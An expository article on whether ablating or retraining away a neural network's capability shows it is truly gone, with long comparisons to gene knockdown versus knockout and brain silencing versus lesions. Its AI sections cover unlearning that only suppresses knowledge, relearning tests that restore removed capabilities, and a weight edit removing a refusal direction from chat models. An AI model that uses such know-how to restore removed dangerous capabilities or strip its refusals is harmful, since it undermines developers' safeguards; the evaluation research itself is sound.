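# Acute Ablation versus Retrained Removal as Evidence That a Capability Is Gone

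## Two ways to remove a capability, and what "gone" can mean

Capability removal means making a trained neural network unable to do something it could do before, or training a network so that it never gains the ability. Developers attempt it to keep dangerous knowledge out of models the public can use and to honour requests to delete personal data. Researchers also use it to find out which part of a network does what.

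There are two broad ways to remove a capability. *Ablation* (or *acute ablation*, to stress the contrast) means replacing the output of part of a trained network while it runs, with no training afterwards. *Retrained removal* means any method in which an optimiser adjusts the network's weights before anyone tests it. The two can lead to very different conclusions about the same capability. A network can fail almost completely when half of its units are disabled, then recover nearly all of its performance after a little training. Knowledge that training has apparently erased can return in fifty more training steps.

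### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million of them. *Activations* are the intermediate results the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they vary with the input. A *forward pass* is one complete run of this computation, from a piece of text to a score for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word).

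Most current language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. A layer does this with two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

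$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. If you unroll this, the stream at the top of the network equals the encoding of the input plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added. This makes ablation convenient, because an experimenter can remove one term from the sum. But removing a term also changes the later ones, because every later component takes the altered stream as input and computes a different output.

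Training is a loop in which the network makes predictions, a *loss* measures how wrong they are, and the optimiser nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* continues this loop on a network that has already been trained, generally with far less data. The optimiser isn't directed to change any particular part of the network, so a lost ability may reappear in a quite different layer if rebuilding it there lowers the loss.

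### Switching a part off

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a typical ablation. They ran a language model of 7 billion parameters on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and noted the score of the token that the model ranked first. Then they ran the same prompt again, replaced the output of a single layer with something else, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. The importance of the layer, on this measure, is the change in that token's score:

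$$\Delta = \text{score}\,(x \mid \text{layer output replaced}) - \text{score}\,(x)$$

The replacement can be a row of zeros or, as in their experiments, the layer's output on another prompt, and the choice matters more than one might expect. The intervention lasts only for that run and leaves the weights unchanged.

According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), researchers rely on ablations of this sort both to evaluate unlearning and to trace which components produce a behaviour. In both cases, they infer what a component contributes from what happens without it. The paper warns that this inference can fail because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one within the same run. This effect, called *self-repair*, involves no learning.

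### Three things that "retrained" can mean

Papers use the word "retrained" for three procedures that have little in common beyond the optimiser.

*Unlearning by fine-tuning* starts from a network that has the capability. The developer picks a *forget set*, the data whose influence should disappear, and a *retain set*, the data on which performance should hold up, then fine-tunes the network to behave as if it had never learned the forget set. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested several of the many methods for doing this on small language models that had learned the birthplaces of 108 fictional people. The goal was to remove 48 of the birthplaces and leave the other 60 intact.

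In *ablation followed by training*, the experimenter disables part of a model and then trains what is left. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did this to DistilBERT, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to identify names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly each responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915. The experiment thus produced both kinds of evidence, and each score alone would suggest a very different conclusion. The further training used the original task data, including place names, so the recovery shows how fast a damaged network relearns something when it is taught again.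 It does not show that the ability would have returned by itself.

*Training from scratch without the part or the data* avoids putting the capability in, so it isn't removal in the ordinary sense. For example, Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games in which no check occurs. A network trained this way, but with otherwise the same training, is a *never-taught model* and serves mainly as a standard of comparison. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes it as the usual gold standard when the aim is privacy.

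In Lo and colleagues' paper, "the retrained model" is a damaged network trained again on the same material, while in much of the unlearning literature it is a new network that was never trained on the material to be removed. Kaleem's never-taught model is a slight variant of the second kind. It starts from an ordinary pretrained model and is then trained on the birthplaces with the 48 left out. Since the people do not exist, the pretrained model could not have known about them, so training from scratch would have gained nothing.

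### When a weight edit is still an ablation

A little algebra shows why we can't distinguish ablation from the other methods by saying that it changes activations and they change weights.

Suppose a component ends in a matrix $W$, so that for an input $x$ it writes $y = Wx$ into the residual stream, and suppose an experimenter wants to remove one direction from what it writes. Call that direction $v$, a column of numbers with length 1. The amount of $v$ in $y$ is the single number $v^\top y$. Taking it out leaves

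$$y - v(v^\top y) = (I - vv^\top)\,y = (I - vv^\top)\,Wx,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. But the right-hand side is just what the component would have written if its matrix had been $(I - vv^\top)W$ all along. Nothing in the argument depends on $x$, so the match is exact for every input.

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$, let $W$ have the rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, and let $x = (1, 1)$. The component outputs $Wx = (3, 4)$. An experimenter who intervenes during the run finds that the output contains 3 units of $v$, subtracts $(3, 0)$, and gets $(0, 4)$. An experimenter who edits the weights replaces $W$ with $(I - vv^\top)W$, which here sets the top row to zero. The new matrix has the rows $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, and it also maps $x$ to $(0, 4)$.

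Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, use the equivalence in practice. They remove a direction $v$ that leads chat models to refuse harmless requests, and they build the removal into the weights to avoid extra computation when the model runs. If the component also adds a constant to its output, $v$ must be removed from that constant too. Removing $v$ from the whole stream means editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that encodes the input. The equivalence also requires a fixed $v$, so no single edited matrix can match an ablation that swaps in activations from a different prompt each time.

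The same method works for several directions at once. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) estimates a "toxic" subspace from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and projects it out of the MLP weights. The result is a new weights file that looks, from the outside, just like one produced by fine-tuning. However, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the edit is a closed-form calculation without gradient descent.

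The two kinds of evidence differ in whether the network has been trained since the removal. After acute ablation, the remaining weights are the same as when the missing part was working, so anything that compensates for the loss must already have been there. If the network has been retrained, weights anywhere in it may have changed, and a test measures the combined effect of the part's absence and any compensation learned in training.

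One method has features of both ablation and retrained removal. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head in 32 and 64 MLP units in 4,096 for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only those parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the training procedure held those parts at zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, the researchers zeroed the parts permanently and trained no further. This is technically an ablation, but the network had already trained with those parts missing, so for most purposes the result belongs with networks trained without the data.

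### Four meanings of "gone"

People who report that a capability is gone may mean any of these:

1. The behaviour does not appear.
2. Nobody can read the information from the activations.
3. The capability is no cheaper to regain than it would be for a never-taught model.
4. Training within a stated budget does not bring it back.

Most evaluations of unlearning measure behaviour, typically how often the model still gives the forgotten answer. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) states that a low score on this measure shows that the model has stopped answering, but not whether the information is still there. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, since there is always another prompt to try. *Suppression* means that the output no longer shows the capability but whatever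 produces it remains in the network.

Kaleem deliberately produced suppression by freezing the lower layers of a model that knew the birthplaces and running the unlearning only on the upper layers. The residual stream in the frozen layers therefore stayed bit-for-bit identical to that of the knowing model. He then compared the suppressed models with a never-taught one on a scale where 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable and values near 0 or 1 mean their scores separate cleanly. The suppressed models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on behaviour, including reworded questions.

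To look beyond a model's output, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the fact (here, the city) from the activations. In Kaleem's GPT-2 models, probes at the last layer distinguished suppressed cases from never-taught ones with scores of 0.81 and 0.89. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, amplified internal features linked to a forgotten class of images and found that most of 12 unlearning methods had left the information in place. Finding the information in these ways is strong evidence that it remains, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that it is gone, since a simple probe detects only information that is simply encoded. In one of Kaleem's runs, an unlearning method called RMU reduced probe accuracy on a model of 0.6 billion parameters to 0.10, the same as for the never-taught model. But when he retaught the unlearned model the facts about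 half of the forgotten people, its accuracy on the other half rose far more than a never-taught model's did. These are tiny models and one-word facts, but the gap is hard to explain if nothing was left.

In that experiment, called a *relearning test*, researchers train the model after the removal and count the data or steps it needs to regain the capability. Shilov and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU regained its original level on biology after 13 million tokens of biology text, while models trained without biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. The comparison depends on how the never-taught model is made. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model trained without the relevant documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model with 1.8 billion parameters, while a model trained without the relevant tokens needed 13 times as many.

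A budget claim drops the comparison and concerns whether an attacker with limited resources could restore the capability. It means little unless the budget is stated. Marosi and Antal mention filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters that withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but that is only 0.055% of what those models saw in pretraining. Their own 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust, and 18% of the Rust programs it wrote would compile. After extra training equal to 13% of the model's original training tokens, this rose to 37%, compared with 41% for a model trained on all the usual Rust documents.

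Measuring the training needed to learn a capability in absolute terms can also lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it relative to a never-taught model. Marosi and Antal withheld from Othello models the rule that a player with no legal move must pass. These models meet the relative standard by definition, yet they learned the rule in about eight optimiser steps. Conversely, Shilov and colleagues' RMU model would pass as cleansed of biology under a test that allowed 5 million tokens of retraining, even though it needed about a seventh as much training as models that had never read the articles.

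### The comparison with genes

Biologists who want to know what a gene does face a similar choice. A *knockdown* reduces the amount of the gene's working RNA or protein, often for a limited time, without changing the gene. A *knockout* is a lasting change to the DNA meant to abolish the gene's function, and the organism has often developed without that function from the start. Knockdown loosely resembles ablation, and knockout loosely resembles retrained removal, though a knockdown is usually partial and an ablation need not be. For some genes, the knockdown does visible harm and the knockout does little or none. This could be because the knockdown damages something besides its target, or because of *compensation*, a change elsewhere in the system that makes up for the lost part. As with retrained removal, it is therefore hard to tell from a healthy organism without the gene whether the gene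 did little or something else took over its work.

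## What knockouts and knockdowns showed about compensation

When researchers knock down the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, embryos develop badly malformed blood vessels. But embryos with a severe mutation in the same gene mostly look normal and grow into fertile adults. Biologists have spent more than a decade working out why, and have found that the difference depends more on what happens to the gene's RNA than on how long the gene has been missing.

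### From gene to protein, and two ways to interrupt it

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. The cell first *transcribes* the gene, or copies it into *messenger RNA* (mRNA). Ribosomes then *translate* the mRNA into protein. They read its letters in groups of three, add one amino acid for each group, and stop when they reach a group that marks the end, called a *stop codon*.

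If a mutation deletes four letters, every three-letter group after the deletion is shifted, because four isn't a multiple of three. The ribosome then adds a run of wrong amino acids and usually soon reaches a *premature stop codon*, which ends the protein too early. Cells destroy many such mRNAs through *nonsense-mediated decay*. In a typical knockout, the cell therefore loses the protein and keeps making RNA that it then breaks down.

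A *morpholino* is a short synthetic molecule that binds to a particular mRNA and stops ribosomes from translating it, without changing the gene. Some morpholinos instead disrupt RNA splicing, which happens before translation. Researchers inject the morpholino into a zebrafish embryo at the one-cell stage, and its effect is temporary. They call the treated embryos *morphants*.

### Healthy mutants and damaged morphants

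Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied the gene for Egfl7, a protein secreted by the cells that line blood vessels. They chose it because earlier results conflicted. Knockdowns had disrupted vessel formation in zebrafish, frogs and human cells, but mouse mutants had no obvious defects.

A four-base deletion in the zebrafish egfl7 gene shortened the encoded protein from 277 amino acids to 77, the last 29 of them wrong. Human cells given this version contained hardly any of the protein. Fewer than 5% of the mutant fish had a brain haemorrhage, and their vessels otherwise looked normal. The morpholino left about a fifth of the Egfl7 protein in place, yet embryos injected with it had severe vascular defects. Since embryos with some Egfl7 did worse than those with little or none, the amount of protein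 could not be all that mattered. Either the morpholino was causing damage of its own, or something was protecting the mutants.

### Giving the knockdown reagent to mutants

If a morpholino harms embryos through something other than its target gene, it should also harm mutants that have no working copy of that gene. Rossi and colleagues tested this by crossing fish that each carried one normal and one mutant copy of *egfl7*. On average, a quarter of the offspring have two normal copies, half have one of each, and a quarter have two mutant copies. They injected the offspring with 1 nanogram of morpholino, picked out 32 embryos with vascular defects, and determined which copies each carried.

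If the mutation made no difference, about 8 of the 32 embryos should have been mutants. Only 3 were, while 12 had one mutant and one normal copy and 17 had two normal copies. The contrast was sharper at half the dose, where 1 of 42 damaged embryos was a mutant, compared with 8 of 10 healthy-looking ones. General toxicity can't produce this pattern. Toxicity does appear at higher doses, where 2 or 4 nanograms switched on *p53*, a stress-related gene that morpholinos are well known to activate as a side effect, but 1 nanogram did not.

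The control has a gap, because a mutant that has compensated might also resist a side effect if whatever stands in for Egfl7 strengthens vessels in general. Results from *CRISPR interference*, a second kind of knockdown in which an inactive DNA-binding protein sits on the gene and blocks transcription, make this explanation less likely. This method reduced *egfl7* RNA by about 60% and caused the same types of defect as the morpholino, although the two have little in common chemically. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, describe a variant of the control that avoids the gap. They alter only the stretch to which the morpholino binds, in a part of the gene that does not code for protein. The embryo should still make the normal protein and have nothing to compensate for, so any defect that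 remains after injection is a side effect.

Other genes have given similar results. *Genetic compensation*, a 2017 review by El-Brolosy and Stainier, describes an earlier use of the control in which mouse cells with a mutated *Azi1* gene resisted a knockdown reagent that impaired normal cells. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* (2019) reports that mutant zebrafish injected with a *tmem33* morpholino grew longer vessels than their injected siblings. Researchers can run the same test on a neural network by ablating a part that the network has already been trained without.

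### What protected the mutants

Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins to find out what mutants had that morphants lacked. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly between mutant and normal embryos. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants and showed no significant rise in morphants. RNA levels of two related genes, *emilin3b* and *emilin2a*, also rose in mutants but not after either type of knockdown.

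Emilins could plausibly substitute for Egfl7 because they share a segment that is important for Egfl7's function. The researchers tested this by injecting emilin RNA together with the morpholino, and the RNA restored normal circulation in a significant proportion of embryos. Without this test, the rise in emilins would be only a correlation. El-Brolosy and Stainier distinguish compensation from *transcriptional adaptation*, in which the mutation itself, rather than the missing function, changes RNA levels. A gene can be involved in transcriptional adaptation without helping to compensate for the missing function.

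The pattern was similar for *vegfaa*. Expression of its closely related sister gene, *vegfab*, rose in *vegfaa* mutants but not in morphants. When Rossi and colleagues gave embryos a defective form of the Vegfaa protein that blocks the normal one, *vegfab* expression also did not rise. The signal therefore had to come from the damaged DNA or the RNA copied from it, not from the lack of working Vegfaa.

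### Decaying RNA as the trigger

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced the signal for compensation to the breakdown of the mutated gene's RNA. They studied mutants of six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes, and a related gene was more active in all of them. This increase persisted in the mutants they supplied with a normal version of the mutated gene.

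Two other mutants had premature stop codons, but their RNA stayed at or near normal levels and expression of related genes did not rise. When the researchers disabled *upf1*, a gene that zebrafish need for nonsense-mediated decay, more of the mutant RNA survived and the adaptation disappeared. They also injected normal embryos with RNA that cells break down quickly because it lacks its protective cap. Expression of related genes rose in these embryos, even though they had no mutation and no missing protein. The same RNA had no such effect when it carried a sequence that protects it from decay.

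A mutant that makes no RNA should then fail to adapt. To test this, the researchers deleted either the whole gene or its *promoter*, the region where transcription starts. For three zebrafish genes and three mouse genes, expression of the related gene no longer rose. Fish without any *egfl7* had pronounced vascular defects, and their emilins rose less than in fish missing only four letters of the gene.

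This last result matters for the dispute about morpholinos because it shows vascular damage without one. But the damage may not come from losing *egfl7* itself, because deleting the whole gene also removes *mir126b*, a small regulatory RNA encoded within it. Earlier work on mice had attributed the vascular defects of *Egfl7* deletions to loss of the mouse version of this RNA. The promoter deletions are more persuasive evidence that such defects can occur without a morpholino. Deleting the *vegfaa* promoter caused a more severe vessel defect than the ordinary mutation, and deleting the *alcama* promoter caused a heart defect that the ordinary mutation did not.

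### How fragments of one RNA raise another gene

The genes that become more active after a mutation tend to resemble the mutated gene. In mouse cells with one of three genes knocked out, El-Brolosy and colleagues found that at least half of the genes with similar sequences became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. In zebrafish, fragments of *hif1ab* RNA increased the activity of the related gene *epas1a* only if they contained sequences that the two genes share.

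mRNA decays in the cytoplasm, but transcription takes place in the nucleus, so something must connect them. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues looked for this link in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (*Science*, 2026). They started with mouse cells that had a mutation in *Actg1*, a gene for one form of actin, the protein that forms much of the cell's internal skeleton. The mutation removes the stop codon, so the cells destroy the mRNA, and expression of the related gene *Actg2* rises. The researchers also gave the cells a working copy of *Actg1* so that a shortage of the protein could not affect the result.

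The researchers then used CRISPR to knock out genes across the whole genome, marked *Actg2* RNA with fluorescent probes, and looked for knockouts that changed the signal. They repeated the screen in normal cells to discard genes that affect *Actg2* for unrelated reasons. Among RNA-binding proteins, ILF3 had the strongest effect, and only in the mutant cells. ILF3 moves between the cytoplasm and the nucleus. Without it, the mutant RNA still decayed but *Actg2* fell, so ILF3 must act after the decay.

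To test whether this was limited to actin, the team cut 147 genes in human cells, 84 of which passed quality control, and measured the RNA of individual cells. They compared the results with data from CRISPR interference, which silences genes without causing RNA decay. A pair of genes counted as a candidate if cutting the first raised the second at least 1.5-fold, and if this rise was at least 1.5 times that seen with interference. In most of the 754 candidate pairs, the second gene fell when the researchers removed ILF3. The other 2,559 pairs, in which interference had raised the second gene more than cutting did, served as controls. Knockdowns also affect many other genes, so the candidates are statistical leads until someone checks them individually. The team did this for two of the cut genes, *DDX21* and *CSNK1E*. All five of the partners they tested rose, and the rise depended on both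 UPF1 and ILF3.

Their working model has these steps:

1. The cell transcribes the mutated gene, but ribosomes cannot translate the RNA properly.
2. The decay machinery breaks the RNA into fragments, and ILF3 binds some of them.
3. The fragments and ILF3 enter the nucleus, where the fragments pair with *antisense RNA*, which the cell transcribes from the opposite strand of a related gene.
4. ILF3 attracts proteins that make the related gene more accessible and help transcription continue along it.

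The best evidence for the pairing step comes from a search for the active part of *Actg1*. The researchers cut its sequence into overlapping pieces of 237 letters, each starting one letter after the last, and tested which pieces raised *Actg2*. The results narrowed the active part to a single window of 75 letters, including 20 in a row that match *Actg2* perfectly. RNA made from this window alone raised *Actg2*. Mutations in the perfect match abolished the effect, while mutations in a less similar part only weakened it. Separately, the researchers attached ILF3 to a protein they could direct to the antisense RNA, and *Actg2* rose without any decay.

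It is less clear which fragments do this in a living cell. The team tested nine short RNAs it had found attached to ILF3. Three raised *Actg2* mildly on their own and more strongly together. Destroying the antisense RNA also raised *Actg2*, and this did not require ILF3. Pairing may therefore work partly by keeping the antisense RNA from suppressing *Actg2*.

### Why permanence is the wrong distinction

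Later experiments showed that organisms do not always compensate for permanent losses and can compensate for temporary ones. The first *egfl7* experiments had suggested that organisms compensate for permanent losses but have no time to compensate for temporary ones.

| Intervention | Lasting change to the gene? | Does its RNA decay abnormally? | Do related genes rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpholino against *egfl7* | No | No, ribosomes just can't translate it | No |
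| CRISPR interference against *egfl7* | No | No, the cell makes less of it | No |
| Four letters deleted from *egfl7* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three letters deleted from *egfl7* | Yes | No | No |
| Whole *egfl7* gene deleted | Yes | No, there is none | Weakly |
| Uncapped *vegfaa* RNA injected into normal embryos | No | Yes, the injected RNA does | Yes |
| Cas13d against *Actg1* | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes from *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (Xie, Jakutis and colleagues, 2025), which used Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA but not DNA, to target *Actg1* RNA in mouse cells with a normal *Actg1* gene. Fourteen hours later, *Actg2* expression had risen, although ACTG1 protein levels had not noticeably changed. The response had begun before there was any loss of protein to compensate for. This is a knockdown by any ordinary definition,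 so the rule that knockdowns do not trigger adaptation holds for morpholinos and CRISPR interference but not for knockdowns in general.

Xie and colleagues also inserted a self-cutting RNA sequence into the gene. This reduced *Actg1* RNA by 53% in one cell line and 93% in another, and *Actg2* rose more in the line that lost more of the RNA. Deleting most or all of *Actg1* raised *Actg2* far less than mutations that cause RNA decay did. The researchers cautiously describe a "TA-like" response. They have some reason for caution, because the DNA around *Actg2* had become more accessible in the cells with decay-causing mutations but not in cells after five days of Cas13d. Long exposure may therefore add something, even though the response starts without it.

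The response also takes time to work. Rochussen, Ma and Griffiths (2025), in *Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells*, cut the gene *Cdc42* in mouse T cells that kill cancerous and infected cells. The protein was usually undetectable within one or two days. In one series of tests, the edited cells killed cancer cells poorly after 66 hours but as well as unedited cells after 138 hours, though the protein was still missing. In most other series, they had overtaken the unedited cells by about 48 hours. Whether T cells appear to need CDC42 to kill therefore depends on how soon after editing they are tested.

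Rochussen and colleagues then ran the reagent-in-mutant control with a drug. A CDC42 inhibitor impaired normal T cells but did not affect the edited ones, so the drug was specific and the edited cells were functioning without CDC42. An inhibitor of Rac1, a related protein, harmed the edited cells more than the normal ones. Inhibiting a suspected replacement is itself a useful test for compensation. Cutting the promoter of *Cdc42* did not raise expression of the three compensating genes they checked. That fits the RNA-decay account, though the promoter edit also removed less of the gene's activity. When they deleted *Rac1* or *Rhoa*, another related gene, the cells showed no comparable improvement.

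### Compensation for a missing protein

Some compensation starts with the cell's response to a missing protein rather than with RNA decay. El-Brolosy and Stainier cite studies of several human and mouse cell lines and tissues in which loss of either of two closely related enzymes, HDAC1 and HDAC2, raises the level of the other, whether researchers knock the gene out or knock it down. This can happen when a protein normally represses a related gene, as the ribosomal protein RPL22 represses *Rpl22l1*. When RPL22 is lost, *Rpl22l1* activity rises, and as a result mice without *Rpl22* show no defect in translation.

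For genes like these, knockout and knockdown may agree and both understate what the gene does. Their agreement therefore does not rule out compensation, although a difference between them can reveal it.

Neural networks have no counterpart to RNA fragments that match related genes. Training responds to a higher loss, which is a consequence of the missing function, so compensation during training resembles the HDAC1 case more than transcriptional adaptation. The *egfl7* findings therefore give no reason by themselves to expect permanent removal in a network to provoke compensation and temporary removal not to. Whether compensation occurs depends on what the compensating process responds to and whether the intervention produces it.

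### How much of the disagreement is side effects

Many biologists had a simpler explanation for healthy mutants and sick morphants, which was that morpholinos cause defects by affecting more than their target gene. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, made zebrafish mutants for more than 20 genes and found that only a small proportion had defects as embryos. For ten of the genes, the mutants lacked the defects previously reported in morphants. The team also compared published morphants with a large public collection of mutants and found that about 80% of the morphant defects were absent from the mutants. They proposed that mutants become the standard for deciding what a gene does.

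Some morpholino defects do look like side effects. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) revisited their own earlier work on the gene *pak4*. Their morpholinos had caused lethal defects that passed the accepted controls of the time. The defects persisted when the researchers suppressed *p53* and disappeared when they supplied *pak4* RNA that the morpholinos could not bind. But when they made mutants with no detectable PAK4 protein, the fish were normal and fertile, so they concluded that the original defects were an artefact. The result also weakens RNA rescue as evidence elsewhere, including in the *egfl7* work. However, the *pak4* mutations shift the reading frame, and such mutations can trigger adaptation, so healthy mutants alone do not settle which explanation is right.

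The same goes for the 80% figure, which counts mismatches without sorting them by cause. Using mutants as the standard assumes that a mutant shows what the gene does, and the *egfl7* experiments show that this assumption can be wrong. But we also can't infer from a few well-documented cases of compensation how many of the other mismatches have the same cause.

By 2017 the two sides had largely agreed on how to proceed. Didier Stainier, whose laboratory did the *egfl7* work, and Nathan Lawson, whose laboratory produced the screen by Kok and colleagues, were among the signatories of Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017), *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*. The guidelines list four possible reasons for a morphant to look worse than a mutant:

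- The morpholino has side effects.
- The mutant compensates.
- The mutation leaves some of the gene's function intact.
- The mother has stocked the egg with normal RNA, which keeps the mutant embryo going but which a morpholino can block.

In *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, Arana and Sánchez (2024) think that maternal supplies explain many of the discrepancies. The guidelines recommend separating side effects from compensation by injecting the morpholino into mutants that lack the gene's function. Any defect the morpholino adds in these mutants is a side effect. If a defect it causes in normal embryos is absent or much weaker in the mutants, compensation is a likely reason.

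### Exceptions to the RNA-decay account

The first steps of transcriptional adaptation may differ from gene to gene. Zebrafish with a mutated *leg1a* gene increase expression of its sister gene, *leg1b*. In *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response* (2023), this response depended on Upf3a, another protein associated with nonsense-mediated decay, and continued without Upf1. In a rival model, Upf3a binds intact RNA with a premature stop codon and acts on related genes directly, without needing RNA fragments. The Cas13d experiments are evidence against this model as a general explanation, because they triggered a response without any premature stop codon. They do not show what happens at *leg1a*, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that Upf1 may matter for other genes.

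RNA decay does not lead to adaptation in every organism. In *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026) examined 282 wild strains of yeast. They found 2,863 cases in which a strain carried one normal copy of a gene and one copy with a mutation that cuts the protein short. The faulty copies contributed less RNA than expected, a sign of decay, but the researchers found no clear sign of transcriptional adaptation. By contrast, El-Brolosy and colleagues had studied zebrafish with one faulty copy of a gene and found, for four different genes, that the normal copy became more active. Marszałek and colleagues suggest that these mutations may do yeast too little harm for a dedicated response to have evolved, though they leave open that some genes whose dosage matters more could be exceptions.

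## When silencing a brain region overstates its role

Neuroscientists also choose between destroying a brain region, which is called a *lesion*, and silencing it for seconds or hours. They silence it with drugs or *optogenetics*, which uses light to control neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. A lesion gives the brain time to compensate, much as some mutant fish compensate for a lost gene. Many researchers therefore considered brief silencing the cleaner test and assumed that the region was responsible for any behaviour that silencing disrupted. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that this reasoning fails for two skills.

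### Rats without motor cortex, finches without Nif

The first skill was pressing a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat settled on its own precise and rather odd sequence of movements. The same laboratory had already destroyed motor cortex in trained rats. Videos accompanying Harvard Gazette's *creatures of habit* (2015) show two of those rats performing their routines, apparently unaffected, on the first day of training after the lesion.

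Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory signal, into the forelimb area of motor cortex in five trained rats. They tested each rat for only ten minutes at a time so that it could not learn to compensate. The rats' paw movements became disorganised and they hit the required interval far less often, while injections of salt solution had no effect. The researchers estimated that the drug silenced a much smaller volume than the lesions had destroyed. They later lesioned motor cortex in one of the five rats, and it performed as well as before ten days after the lesion.

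Exciting motor cortex with light also disrupted the lever sequence in five other rats, even though the stimulation was too weak to move a resting animal's limbs.

The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A small brain region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which most researchers think generates the song's timing. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their syllables did not differ measurably from before, but they sang a little more slowly throughout the week of recordings.

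In five other birds the team silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their sounds were variable and unstructured, like those of a young bird just starting to learn or an adult that has lost HVC. Two further tests suggest that the drug was not acting by leaking into nearby HVC. The same dose injected above Nif, and nearer to HVC, left the song intact, and in two birds a third of the dose in Nif was about as disruptive as the full amount. In an earlier study, silencing Nif in adult finches had no obvious effect. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative, partly because of doubts about how much drug those birds received.

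### What happens in HVC

HVC seemed the most likely cause, because it suddenly loses an input when Nif is silenced. To observe the effect, the researchers implanted electrodes in advance, then destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds, and most of the analysis covers those four.

HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery is exponential, the shortfall $t$ hours after the lesion is

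$$\text{shortfall}(t) = \text{shortfall}(0)\, e^{-t/3.4},$$

so about 37% of it remains after 3.4 hours and 5% after 10 hours. The activity that accompanies singing took longer. The birds sang again after a little over an hour, at first with some badly degraded songs, and the song was reliably back to its old form by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in such recordings.

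Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed. That would be hard to explain if the current itself had disrupted HVC, because every bird received it. The song therefore seems to break down because HVC is tuned to an input that has suddenly disappeared, even though HVC can produce the song without it. Ablating part of an artificial network can overstate that part's role in the same way.

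### Recovery without practice

An animal that recovers after a lesion may have relearned the task. Relearning is hard to rule out for seeing or walking, because an injured animal practises them all day. Otchy and colleagues chose skills that an animal uses in only one situation. A rat can't practise a timed lever sequence without the lever, and a finch that has just had brain surgery doesn't sing for a day or two.

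The skills were also distinctive enough to recognise. A rat that had to relearn the task might well find different movements, but the lesioned rats used their old ones when they returned to it. The finches with Nif destroyed on both sides likewise sang their own songs on the first day they sang again. The birds with electrodes in HVC are weaker evidence against relearning, because they were singing while they recovered.

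The researchers suspected that *homeostatic regulation*, rather than practice, restored the skill. In this process, neurons adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity within a normal range. To test whether this could work, the researchers simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons. Each group activates the next, and each neuron also receives its own fluctuating input from Nif.

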